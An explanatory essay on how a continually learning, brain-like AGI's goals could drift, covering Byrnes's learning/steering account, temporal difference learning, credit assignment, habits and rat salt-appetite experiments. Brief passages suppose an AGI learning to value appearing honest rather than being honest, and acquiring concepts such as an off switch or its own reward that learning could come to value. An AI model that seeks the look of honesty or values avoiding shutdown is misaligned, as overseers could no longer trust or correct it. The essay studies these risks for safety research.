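# Value drift in brain-like AGI through lifelong learning, habits and concept change

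## What a brain-like AGI is and what could change its goals

A brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a hypothetical machine that could do the full range of intelligent work that people and their societies do, using the same kinds of learning algorithm as the human brain. Like a brain, it would keep learning for as long as it ran. It would learn what to want as well as facts about the world, so its goals after ten years could differ from its goals after a month. Value drift is a lasting change in what a system seeks, whether or not anyone would approve of the change. For example, a boy who stops enjoying pulling the wings off flies has undergone value drift, and so has a retired doctor who starts drinking heavily.

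Part of any such drift would depend on what the programmers chose to reward, and part would result from how the system learns, regardless of what they chose. Distinguishing the two requires a fairly precise description of the system. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has developed one in a long series of posts, *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

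Byrnes sorts the regions of the brain by whether they "learn from scratch". *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* defines such a region as one whose outputs start as random noise and become useful to the animal only through learning during its life. A neural network that starts from random weights fits this definition, as does an empty flash drive. Byrnes includes the cortex, the cerebellum, and the striatum, which lies beneath the cortex and has a central role in reward and choice. Together with the hippocampus and other regions he groups with them, these structures make up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume, and he calls them the Learning Subsystem. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is his Steering Subsystem. It works from birth and holds the innate drives, the built-in rules that make pain bad and eating when hungry good.

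Learning from scratch is a narrower idea than the blank slate, because the genome still supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns. Byrnes gives the made-up example of a bird that hatches with an innate standard for how a good song sounds but no knowledge of how to sing one. The bird learns to sing by trial and error, yet people would call its singing innate. The same arrangement would explain how similar learning machinery can produce very different animals. An essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of squirrels, which learn to bury nuts, and humans, who learn to deceive each other, though their learning regions have largely the same structure.

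This division makes it hard to build in a specific goal. The drives sit in regions that don't represent concepts such as debt, promotion or solar cells. Those concepts form in the cortex, in neurons that no genome could specify in advance. Natural selection would presumably favor an animal that placed a high value on the idea of having many descendants, but the genome can't wire in that value because nothing determines beforehand which neurons will encode the idea (and some people never form it). A programmer who wanted an AGI to value curing Alzheimer's would face the same problem, because that concept would lie somewhere inside an enormous unlabeled data structure that the machine had built.

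Byrnes proposes that a set of predictor circuits, perhaps hundreds or thousands, links innate drives to learned concepts. He calls these circuits Thought Assessors. Each takes in activity from the cortex and learns to predict one signal from the steering part, such as goosebumps, tears, or, most important for goals, an overall rating of good or bad. The circuit keeps connections from inputs that help it predict the signal, and its other connections fade. After someone has eaten enough candy, just thinking of candy triggers a prediction of sweetness. So on this account, innate drives act on concepts only through learned predictions, which further learning can change.

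### Actor, critic and model

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes brain-like AGI as a yet-to-be-invented variation on "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". Each word in that phrase stands for a definite part of the system.

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward and punishment. A child who touches a hot stove probably won't do it again. In software, the reward is a number computed by a rule called the reward function; in the brain, innate drives produce the reward. "Model-based" means that the system has a world model, a learned store of concepts and expectations, which it uses to try out plans in thought before acting. A child with such a model can predict that a hot stove in another kitchen will burn too, without touching it. A component called the actor comes up with thoughts and actions, and another called the critic rates them. The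 value function consists of the critic's learned estimates of the value of thoughts, plans and situations. The value it gives to a single concept is that concept's valence.

Suppose a woman leaving work thinks of going to the gym. The actor has produced this thought from the world model, and the critic rates it as mildly good. Then she thinks of a new café. The critic rates this thought higher, so it replaces the gym and stays in her mind long enough for her to walk there. The coffee turns out to be terrible. The drives now deliver a worse result than the critic had estimated, so the estimate comes down. That could mean a lower value for that café, for coffee, or for going out after work at all. Credit assignment determines which thoughts or actions gain or lose value when a reward arrives, so her later tastes depend on it.

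The brain differs from the textbook version in some respects. Byrnes gives the critic many dimensions instead of a single score, as he noted when he announced the finished series, and he thinks the brain's rewards depend partly on what a person is thinking, as well as on what they do. He also strictly distinguishes desire from behavior. For example, he wants to visit Paris but has never been there. The desire is in his brain and may someday affect what he does, but it has not done so yet. A learned desire in this sense is any concept or plan that the system seeks because learning has given it positive value. Drift can therefore go unnoticed, because a machine might acquire or lose a desire long before it meets a situation where the change affects its behavior.

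Byrnes holds that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from the innate drives. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that if the reward function of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games by planning with a learned model, always returned zero, the program would emit random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice. He adds that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus behind parenting and sociability, just as they have for aggression. These points are decent evidence that no desire arises without any reward at all, but much weaker evidence that the drives determine *which* desires a learner ends up with. Two people with near-identical drives and different histories can want quite different things, and much of value drift consists of changes in desires that the drives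 don't determine.

### Two kinds of learning that never stop

Byrnes separates two learning processes that run throughout life. One updates beliefs from what the senses deliver. The other updates desires from reward.

If someone hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, her world model changes but her desires don't. But if she tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant, she gains a new desire to do it again. Unpleasant experiences can also remove desires. People with depression may start to find things they used to enjoy unpleasant, and stop wanting to do them.

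New beliefs can change behavior without changing goals. A traveler who wants to see Uganda's capital, and thinks it is Entebbe, will change her destination when she learns it is Kampala, but she still wants to see the capital. Changed behavior alone is therefore poor evidence of value drift, and some of what looks like drift is probably just people learning facts.

Byrnes expects the desire process to use temporal difference learning or something like it, a method that corrects each estimate of value using what happens shortly afterwards. He describes its product as a snap reaction that a thing is good or bad, which is rather different from knowledge in the everyday sense. He also thinks programmers could in principle slow or stop this process, but that an AGI has to keep learning how the world works to get anything important done.

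### Who is building one, and what neuroscientists dispute

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, but as of late 2026 at least two well-funded groups are working towards one. The startup Flourish, founded in 2025 by the former Amazon executive Rob Williams and the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon, raised $500 million in June 2026, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company estimates that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain, and hopes to cut that use by more than an order of magnitude. More relevant to drift, Flourish wants to build systems that learn continuously, and its long-term bet is that the brain has a core algorithm that researchers can find, according to Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, which excerpts a Wired report.

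The second group is the Astera Institute. In December 2025 it set up a neuroscience program under Doris Tsao, known for her work on how the brain recognizes faces, with at least $600 million over ten years (Astera, 2025). Two months later, in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, co-founder Jed McCaleb (2026) announced that Astera had hired George from Google DeepMind to lead research on brain-inspired AGI and was committing over $1 billion to that effort over the next decade.

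Funding doesn't indicate when brain-like AGI will arrive. If he has to name a figure, Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he allows that it could take less time or more. He argues against much longer estimates because engineers would have to copy only the brain's learning algorithms, which he expects to be far simpler than what an adult brain has learned by using them. Brain-like AGI may also never matter much. The Asterisk essay acknowledges that many AI researchers think large language models can get by without continuous learning, and if they are right, the brain may have little to teach us about AI safety.

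The neuroscience is also in dispute, starting with learning from scratch. Byrnes expects support from connectionist modelers such as Randall O'Reilly, and from Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who now works at Astera. He expects opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the mind contains innate specialized modules, and from Joshua Tenenbaum's school of cognitive science. These are largely his guesses, because few neuroscientists have taken up the question as he frames it.

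A cortex that learns from scratch can contribute nothing useful until it has learned something, so studying newborns should help test whether the cortex works this way. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who concluded that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. But evidence from infants is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns really imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue. Abilities seen in a three-month-old may also be learned, since the baby has been awake for about 4 million seconds and learning may start in the womb.

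Other evidence fits the theory but is a weak test of it. A 2023 Nature study described in the Asterisk essay found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would be expected if those regions contained detailed evolved instructions and the cortex were a general learner, but it does not show that the cortex starts out empty. The essay is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details", and nobody has fully worked out some of its parts, including the Thought Assessors.

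Engineers could build a system that learns from scratch even if the brain turned out not to, and the mechanisms of drift require only learned concepts, learned values and a continuing reward signal. Whether the brain learns from scratch matters more when human experience is used to predict how machines will drift. If innate content in the cortex helps keep human values steady, a machine without that content could drift further than the human record suggests.

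### Where change can occur

"Its goals changed" can mean at least four things in a system like this, and they call for different evidence.

- The innate drives may change. Byrnes treats them as mostly fixed, but he cites a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that raises aggression in animals that keep winning fights, and one in rats that raises the baseline appetite for salt after repeated, dangerous salt loss. In a machine, someone could simply edit the reward function.
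- The value given to a concept may change while the drives stay the same. The woman at the café has the same palate as before, and now thinks less of the place.
- The concept itself may change. Someone who wants to "eat healthily" and reads a good deal about nutrition may end up buying the opposite of what she used to buy, with her enthusiasm for healthy eating intact. Byrnes describes concepts as fuzzy bundles of associations that shift as a person learns and thinks, which makes them an unsteady base for a goal.
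- The routine of action may change. A man who has moved house finds himself driving to the old address. Byrnes compares habits to caching, in which a computer stores a result to avoid working it out again, and a stored plan can outlive the reasons for it.

Unlike the other items on the list, the habit is not a change in goals by the strict definition, because the man does not *want* to go to his old house. It is included because an observer who sees only behavior could easily mistake it for a desire, and because a routine that runs for years affects which rewards the system encounters, and so what it learns to value.

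Each of these changes happens in people, who have human drives. To find out which claims about human drift carry over to a machine, one can imagine replacing the innate drives while keeping the learning architecture, and ask whether each claim still follows. If it does, it is a drive-independent prediction. The replacement is easy to picture in Byrnes's account, because a brain-like AGI would have what he calls a reward function slot in its source code, where programmers could put whatever they liked.

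The claim that a concept gains value if it regularly comes just before a reward doesn't depend on any particular reward. It would still hold if hunger, pain and the wish for company were replaced with a drive that rewards better solar cells. The claim that adults come to care intensely about their own children would fail, because nothing in the architecture would produce that care without the drives behind parenting. Many claims fall in between. If someone reports that people's values settle down in middle age, the cause might be a learning rate that falls with age, a change in the drives, or thirty years in the same job and marriage. The test gives no answer until someone has separated these causes.

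This is a thought experiment that nobody can run on a person. Drives and learning are also harder to separate than the word "slot" implies. Byrnes suspects, for example, that human compassion relies on a learned detector of other people that updates only when people are physically present. If so, removing the drive would also remove a rule about learning. The replacement also has to be a workable set of drives, probably including something like curiosity in the early stages. A learner with an empty slot would have no goals that could drift, like MuZero with its reward stuck at zero.

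## How reward attaches value to new concepts

A brain-like AGI could want only things it had a concept of. In Byrnes's example, a person can like or dislike football because "football" is a learned concept in her world model. She can't like a pattern of sights and sounds she has never conceived of, or plan to bring it about, even if it would delight her when it happened.

A reader of Byrnes's series objected that someone who enjoys the affection of two species of cat surely already likes a third, similar species that she hasn't met. Byrnes replied that she *would* like it if the thought occurred to her, which is different from already liking it. Similarly, a woman would probably find it odd to be asked whether she already thought her boyfriend was cute a year before she knew he existed. The distinction matters for anything that plans, because plans consist of concepts, and the third cat can't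 appear in her plans until she has some idea of it.

Every new concept is a possible new goal. An AGI that designs solar cells might start out with no concept of a patent, a rival laboratory or an off switch. After a year's work it would probably have all of these concepts, and learning could give any of them a positive or negative value. It could also form a concept of its own reward signal. On Byrnes's account, this alone wouldn't make it want reward, because credit assignment would also have to mark the concept as good. He thinks credit assignment has done this in nearly all humans, who want to feel good but want other things too. Another reader suggested never feeding the reward signal into the AGI's world model, so that it couldn't form the concept, but conceded that this would stop working once the AGI started looking through its own memory.

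Some psychologists doubt that people have to learn all their concepts. In *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Clark Barrett argue that motives and concepts evolved in close connection. Byrnes instead proposes that people have crude innate detectors, such as those for faces and human voices, and that learning builds the concept of a person around them. But even if Tooby and colleagues are right, innate ideas could cover only the kinds of thing that our ancestors dealt with for a very long time, so the many people who want a pension, for example, must have learned that concept.

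A new concept can affect behavior before it has its own history of reward. As a reader pointed out to Byrnes, an AI playing a video game can take precautions against a new kind of enemy without first losing to it. The AI already values winning, and its world model predicts that the enemy will prevent a win. The enemy's negative value depends on that prediction, and disappears if the enemy turns out to be harmless. For a concept to acquire a value of its own, the system needs a rule for learning values from experience.

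### How value moves back from a reward

The simplest such rule is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a classic account of conditioning in animals. Matthias Hennig's *Lecture 28*, from an Edinburgh University course on cognitive science, gives an equivalent of this formula: new value = old value + α(R − old value). R is the reward received, and the learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one experience changes the value. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, a measure of surprise. If a bell always comes before food, the bell's value rises until it matches the food's, then stops because the food is no longer a surprise.

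The Rescorla–Wagner rule fails in second-order conditioning. Once a dog has learned that a bell means food, an experimenter can pair a light with the bell and give no food. The light still gains value, although under the rule its value should stay at zero because no reward arrives with it.

Temporal difference learning solves this by counting the estimated value of whatever comes next, as well as any reward:

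V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the present state (for a brain-like AGI, the present thought or situation) and s′ is the next state. V(s) and V(s′) are their estimated values, r is the reward received between s and s′, and α is the learning rate as before. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes value one step ahead count slightly less than immediate reward. The arrow means that the right side replaces the old estimate. The expression in square brackets is again a prediction error, equal to the reward plus the value now expected, minus the value expected before.

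Suppose a man has just bought his first smartphone. The thought "reach for phone" (A) leads to the thought "open app" (B), and the app gives a reward of 1. Nothing of value follows B. Let the learning rate α be 0.5 and the discount factor γ be 0.9, with both values starting at 0. Each round updates A before B, because he reaches for the phone before he opens the app.

In round one, A stays at 0 because B, the thought it leads to, is still worth 0. The app then gives a reward of 1, and B moves halfway toward it, to 0.5. In round two, A moves halfway toward 0.9 × 0.5, to 0.225, and B rises to 0.75. After three rounds, A is 0.45 and B is 0.875. From round four onwards, the app becomes dull and gives no reward.

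| Round | Reward from the app | Value of A, "reach for phone" | Value of B, "open app" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

In round four A, the value of reaching for the phone, still rises, although the reward has gone. When the man reaches for his phone, he hasn't yet discovered that the app is dull, so B, the value of opening the app, is still 0.875 and raises A to about 0.62. B drops after he opens the app. For the next few rounds he values reaching for the phone more than opening the app, even though opening the app was his only reason to reach for it.

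So a means can acquire a value of its own, but under this rule the value doesn't last if he keeps testing it, and by round ten A is below 0.05. Byrnes likewise says in *Social drives 1* (2025) that desires in general persist only if they capture a real, lasting pattern in the reward function, and that otherwise the learner promptly loses them.

The value updates promptly only if the learner keeps checking. If the man had locked his phone in a drawer after round four, A would have stayed at 0.62 until he checked it again, because the rule updates only the states that he passes through. A lasting separation between a desire and its original reward therefore needs some further cause. Two such causes are habit and a lack of testing, the latter emphasized by shard theory, an account of how learners' own choices shape their values.

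Reward attaches value to new concepts in the same way whatever the reward is for. A reader of Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gave the example of an AI that gets reward when somebody is stabbed, and an overseer who injures someone this way each time the AI solves a sudoku. The AI would start to anticipate reward as it filled in each row, and so would come to value sudoku. Earlier in the same exchange, Byrnes had argued that learned values mostly reflect regularities in the environment. A mouse that has learned that a certain smell comes before cheese generally unlearns this fairly quickly when the cheese stops coming. Both are right that this process can attach value to almost anything, and that the value usually fades when the regularity ends, provided the learner is still there to observe the change.

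### Does the brain use this rule?

The main evidence that brains do something similar comes from dopamine. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz and two colleagues proposed that short bursts of activity in the dopamine neurons of the midbrain carry the temporal difference error, the quantity in the square brackets. Once monkeys had learned that a signal came before juice, these neurons fired a burst at the signal and no longer at the juice. If the juice didn't arrive, they fired less than usual when it was due. The formula predicts both results, and many later experiments have supported the proposal.

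The theory that dopamine signals errors in reward prediction has rivals. In 2022 Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory argued that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, and that the animal then works backwards from a reward to whatever usually comes before it, whereas in temporal difference learning it works forwards from a cue to what follows. Neuroscientists have also found dopamine signals at the back of the striatum that track threats and the animal's own actions, and these don't look like errors about reward. Some theorists are trying to fit these signals into a refined version of the prediction error theory.

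The forward and backward accounts have similar implications for value drift, because on both, a concept that regularly comes before reward gains value. They differ on how fast this happens and on which of several candidate causes gains the value. The numbers in the table therefore illustrate one rule and are not a forecast for people or machines. Engineers could also build temporal difference learning into an AGI whatever the brain uses, as they have done in many existing systems.

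### Which thought gets the credit

The formula assumes that the system is in one definite state at a time. But a man eating cake may also be aware of the friend across the table and the song on the radio, and his brain has to determine which of these gains value. Byrnes thinks that, to a first approximation, the credit goes to whatever thought is active at that moment. When someone takes a bite of prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake, the active thought is of eating it, so that thought becomes linked to sweetness and gains a positive valence. Byrnes describes credit assignment as "some dumb algorithm in the brain" and stresses that nobody chooses its results. Someone who unexpectedly wins a prize may come to value hard work or the lucky underwear he had on.

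Built-in biases modify this rule. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before an electric shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they don't easily learn to feel sick at a sound or to freeze at a taste. Byrnes suggests the wiring may explain this. If the circuit that predicts nausea receives information about tastes but not sounds, it can't learn to predict nausea from a sound.

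The timing of the brain's update also affects which concepts gain or lose value. Suppose a man is thinking about last night's television show when somebody punches him in the back. If his brain immediately linked the pain to what he was thinking about, he would later expect back pain whenever he thought of the show. Byrnes thinks the brain mostly avoids this by shifting attention to the punch before it updates the values, though a weak false link may remain.

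The delay is much longer for food poisoning, because bad food typically takes a few hours to make an animal sick. An animal that feels nauseous comes to dislike whatever it tasted a few hours earlier, which is called conditioned taste aversion. Byrnes cites a 2015 paper by Adaikkan and Rosenblum on the insular cortex, the area that models tastes. Neurons there enter a special molecular state when they fire and stay in it for several hours. He proposes that the aversion attaches to whichever neurons are in this state, known as an eligibility trace, when the animal feels nauseous. This bias presumably saves lives on average, but it can also cause an aversion to harmless food. One reader's brother liked mushrooms as a child until the family ate some at a restaurant and he got carsick on the winding mountain roads home. He hated mushrooms from then on.

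Credit assignment also favors the first concept that predicts a reward well. Once that concept is learned, no prediction error remains, so another concept that would predict the reward equally well gains no value. A later concept can displace the first only if it predicts the reward better. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking".

This could do real damage in an AGI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines an AGI that gets reward when a particular person, Hugh, approves of it. Its programmers hope that it will come to value honesty. But Hugh expresses approval every time the AGI gets this reward, even when honesty isn't involved. Byrnes expects the AGI to learn to value *coming across* as honest first, because that is what Hugh reacts to. By the blocking argument, honesty itself would then explain little of the reward that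 coming across as honest didn't already explain, except when Hugh finds out the truth.

Some apparent errors of credit assignment actually come from innate reactions. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett tells of a date on which butterflies in her stomach made her think she was in love, when they were the first signs of flu. Byrnes long used this story as an example of credit assignment going wrong, but he removed it in January 2026 after deciding that the credit assignment in her brain had worked as it should. In his view, an innate reaction had been triggered for an unusual reason, and her brain had learned from it in the ordinary way. In a machine, programmers would have to fix a misfiring innate reaction by changing the reward function, and faulty credit assignment by changing the learning rule.

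Finally, credit assignment responds much more strongly to experience than to information. Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He knows it would give him intense feelings and has read papers on how it acts on dopamine, yet he is more or less indifferent to the thought of taking it. People get addicted to cocaine from using it, not from reading about it. By the same logic, an AGI could correctly predict that an activity would bring it enormous reward and still not want to do it until it had tried it once. A long record of stable goals would then be weak evidence about the AGI's goals after the first try.

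Experience in this sense includes thinking. If an important person said something puzzling to you an hour ago and you now realize that it was a compliment, the reward comes with the realization. A system whose drives respond to its thoughts could therefore change its values by thinking, without any new external event.

### How means become ends

Byrnes described his own phone use much like the worked example. When he first had a smartphone, he would take it out of his pocket to check Twitter, and the thought of doing so appealed to him only because of the Twitter part. After a while, he was reaching into his pocket without knowing why.

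This can happen because the temporal difference rule gives each state a value without recording where that value came from. "Reach for phone" might have a value of 0.45 because it leads to something else, while the taste of a biscuit has a value of 0.45 because it is mildly pleasant, and the critic would rate them the same. Byrnes's *Valence & Normativity* treats valence as what all desires, preferences and values are made from. In *Social drives 1*, he writes that a concept that was active just before a reward now seems good "as an end in itself".

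An early version of his series went further and argued that brain algorithms contain no deep distinction between means and ends. He deleted that passage in January 2026 because he judged everything in it to be wrong, confused or redundant. People can tell means from ends when they reflect. Someone who wears a watch knows that she wears it to check the time. But that knowledge is part of her world model, and the value she places on the watch is stored without any indication of whether the watch is a means or an end. This narrower claim about storage follows from the learning rule and doesn't depend on the deleted passage.

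Programmers could label the sources of a machine's values by giving it a separate value function for each innate drive. They could then see that a thought was attractive mainly because of curiosity, for example, even if ten steps lay between the thought and anything that satisfied curiosity. But they would have to check separately whether those steps still led to something that satisfied it.

Psychologists noticed long ago that means turn into ends. The best-known account is *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), by the American psychologist Gordon Allport. In one of his examples, a man first goes to sea to earn a living and still longs for it years later, when he is a wealthy banker. In others, a good workman does careful work even when it costs him money, and a miser goes on hoarding long after he has enough. Allport held that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then become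 independent of them, so that any remaining bond is "historical, not functional". He called this functional autonomy.

Temporal difference learning explains the first half of this story, in which going to sea acquires a value of its own while it still earns the sailor a living. It is less able to explain the second half, in which the value persists after the original reward is gone. The banker is the easier case because he no longer goes to sea, so nothing corrects his estimate. Even then, the rule implies that his longing should stay the same, whereas Allport reports that it can grow. The miser is harder to explain because he tests the value of saving every day, so by the rule it should have faded.

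These motives may still bring reward, but of a different kind. The workman is proud of his work, and the miser may feel safer with each coin. In *Notes on technical alignment*, Byrnes describes one way a new reward could take over from an old one. Bob loves the taste of wine. He meets other people who love wine, finds them exciting and begins to admire them. People have an innate drive to be liked by those they admire, so it now feels good to Bob to think of himself as a wine connoisseur. If his palate later failed, pride might keep him going to tastings. But this explanation needs a drive for approval, and a machine without one would get no such support for its old desires. The banker's explanation requires only that a value go untested, which could happen in a machine with any drives.

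Allport also cited animal experiments, but they support him less than his anecdotes do. Willard Olson put collodion, a solution that dries to a film, on rats' ears, which made the rats scratch and clean them. A month after the experiment began, a microscope showed no irritation, but the rats were still cleaning their ears a great deal. Allport acknowledged that the experiment didn't show whether the behavior was permanent. In another experiment, rats that had learned a long path to a goal kept using it "for a time" after learning a shorter one. Slow fading would produce both results, and the temporal difference rule predicts slow fading when the learning rate is low.

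His most persuasive cases are phobias that follow a single shock and last a lifetime. Ordinary bad associations fade. A discussion under Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) considers someone who has seen a spider jump out of an exercise bike. The person then treats exercise bikes as weak evidence of danger, but a series of harmless bikes presumably removes that association, a process psychologists call extinction. Byrnes thinks a phobia can survive because the fearful prediction sets off the body's alarm, which the brain then treats as confirmation, so even thousands of harmless garden spiders may fail to correct it. This would be a further cause of lasting detachment, but only if the system's predictions can trigger the reactions they predict, a feature engineers could choose to leave out.

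The psychologist William McDougall raised a good objection to this idea. If means turn into motives, he asked, why don't perfected skills such as walking and dressing acquire more and more driving force? Allport replied that only unfinished skills have driving force. A toddler walks for the sake of walking, whereas an adult walks to get somewhere, and interests such as science last because nobody completes them. The temporal difference rule gives a simpler answer, which is that the value of a means levels off at the discounted value of whatever it leads to. "Reach for phone" could therefore never have risen above 0.9, however many times the man did it. The rule doesn't explain why unfinished things have an extra pull. Explaining that may require a separate drive, such as curiosity.

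### Where moral values come from

Morality is a difficult case for any theory that traces all value to reward, because moral convictions often require large sacrifices and seem to bring no reward. Byrnes answers that the reward comes from social drives. A 2026 preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* traces compassion, spite, norm-following and the sense of justice to a set of innate reactions. On this view, someone who reasons her way to a moral principle keeps it because thinking about it feels good, and that feeling comes largely from those drives.

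In the comments on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, one reader argued that the post overstates the role of the drives. The reader thought that people's world models absorb much of morality from culture, which reflects social instincts, but also the advantages of cooperation among selfish people and deliberate reasoning that extends instincts well beyond their natural range. The reader's main example was utilitarianism. Very few people before the 18th century had anything like its general concern for everyone's welfare, and for most of history people lived alongside slaves, saw them suffer daily and had no objection. Some people now feel this concern viscerally, because they have thought about it so much that it has passed from their beliefs into their values.

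Byrnes agreed that culture matters but disagreed about how people absorb it. He thinks their drives make them want to absorb it, and that they especially copy the habits and preferences of people they admire. Bob could also have become a wine connoisseur this way, without any special love of the taste, if all his friends had admired connoisseurs. Byrnes thinks utilitarians draw mostly on compassion, which is innate, just as xenophobes draw on other innate forces. He pointed out that no movement campaigns for a goal as arbitrary as trees having an even number of leaves.

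Another reader doubted that people are deeply kind, guessing that at least 1 to 5 percent would go on harming others for gain if they were certain to get away with it. This reader gave more weight to the police and the need for trading partners as reasons people behave well. Byrnes largely accepted this. He uses human kindness as proof that a learning system *can* care about others, and makes no claim about how many people do.

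The argument about leaves is a good one, but it shows only that drives rule some moralities out. The history of slavery is at least as informative, because human drives can hardly have changed much in the few centuries during which opinion reversed. Drives seem to supply a range of things that people can come to care about, while culture and argument strongly influence which of them a particular person ends up caring about. The mechanism allows for this because a moral idea that someone has just reached by reasoning is a new concept like any other, and can gain value if thinking about it brings some reward, whether from compassion or from the approval of friends.

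The disagreement has practical consequences for a machine with different drives. The first reader hoped that engineers could distill the better part of human moral thought into a value function that an AI would "feel viscerally", and said he would rather be ruled by something with the morals of Claude Opus, Anthropic's language model, than by a randomly chosen person. Byrnes replied that today's language models behave acceptably mainly because they learn by imitating human writing, and that he doesn't expect brain-like AGI to learn that way. If he is right, a brain-like AGI without social drives could read everything people have written about justice and become very good at predicting what they would call unjust, while caring little or nothing about it.

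## Whether learned desires follow a change in the drives

Suppose programmers reward a brain-like AGI for making better solar cells, then delete that reward after a year. Depending on what its learning has stored, the AGI might lose interest the same day or keep wanting better solar cells for months.

Learning might store a finished value, as the temporal difference rule does. Deleting the reward would then leave the value of "work on solar cells" unchanged until the machine did more of that work and received no reward. Alternatively, learning might store a prediction of what the machine will experience, such as a more efficient cell, and the innate drives would rate that prediction each time it came up. In that case, the desire would change as soon as the drives did.

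Neuroscientists have tested these possibilities in rats by changing what their bodies need. A shortage of sodium makes a much better test than hunger. Laboratory feed contains plenty of salt, so most laboratory rats have never run short of it, whereas an adult rat has been hungry before and may have learned one value for food when hungry and another for food when full.

### The salt experiments

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with water three times as salty as the sea. Rats normally refuse to drink this, so the researchers squirted it into their mouths through a tube. Before each squirt, a metal lever came out of the wall and a sound played. A second lever on the opposite wall came out with a different sound before a squirt of sugar water. A third lever predicted nothing. The rats learned to nibble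 the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats one night with two drugs that mimic severe sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers again, without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behavior toward the other two levers didn't change, so the drugs hadn't just made the rats more active.

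The salt water had always tasted disgusting to these rats. When they tasted it later that day, they licked their lips and paws, which rats do when they like a taste, about 40 times as much as on any day before. Tasting it didn't make the lever more attractive. Five days later, with their sodium back to normal, the rats found the lever partly repulsive again, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the test.

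If the rats had stored only a finished value for the lever, it should have stayed repulsive until they had tasted salt in the new state. The experiment used only twelve rats, but essentially all of them changed. Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, points out another possible explanation. The rats may have occasionally been slightly short of sodium while growing up, and their feed may have tasted slightly salty, so they could have already learned in a mild form that salt is good when they lack it. He thinks this is less likely than a true instant change, but worth checking.

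The reversal isn't value drift, because it lasted only as long as the shortage. It is also narrower than a change of plan, because the lever wasn't salty and pressing it had never produced salt, so the rats gained nothing by chewing it. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, calls this kind of pull "wanting", in quotation marks, to separate it from deliberate desires that people can state and reason about. The technical term is incentive salience.

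### A formula for "wanting"

Berridge's laboratory had already seen a similar change in brain activity. Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience*, reported that a new bodily state can give a cue incentive salience even if the animal has never liked what the cue predicts. They recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that relays reward signals. Once the rats were short of sodium, a tone that predicted salt caused at least as much firing as a tone that predicted sugar. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, used these data to support a formula:

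Ṽ(sₜ) = r̃(rₜ, κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁)

Here Ṽ(sₜ) is how strongly the animal "wants" the cue now, rₜ is the learned reward that goes with the cue, and V(sₜ₊₁) is the stored value of whatever comes next, which the discount factor γ reduces. The new term, κ (kappa), is a positive number that represents the state of the body. When that state is the same as during training, κ is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary stored value. An appetite raises κ above 1, and having had enough lowers it below 1. Each appetite has its own κ, so a need for salt can change the animal's "wanting" for the salt lever but not for the sugar lever.

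The function r̃ combines rₜ with κ in one of two ways. It either multiplies them, giving κ × rₜ, or adds a logarithm, giving rₜ + log κ. Suppose the salt lever has a learned reward of −1 and nothing of value follows it. With natural logarithms, the two versions give these results:

| κ | Multiplying: κ × (−1) | Adding: −1 + log κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2 | −2.61 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | −0.31 |
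| 5 | −5 | 0.61 |

Multiplying −1 by a positive number always gives a negative number, and a stronger need for salt would make the lever more repulsive. Adding log κ instead raises the value as the need grows, and makes it positive once κ passes about 2.72.

Multiplying by a negative κ would also turn −1 into a positive number, but it would reverse the animal's preferences among similar things. If three strengths of salt water had values of −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 would make the most disgusting one the favorite. Adding the same amount to all three keeps them in the same order. Zhang and colleagues therefore use addition where a value changes sign, and multiplication where it only grows or shrinks, as when a hungry animal finds food more attractive.

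So someone has to know whether the sign will change before choosing a version. The formula also doesn't specify how large κ is for a given shortage, so it describes the rats' reversal better than it predicts it.

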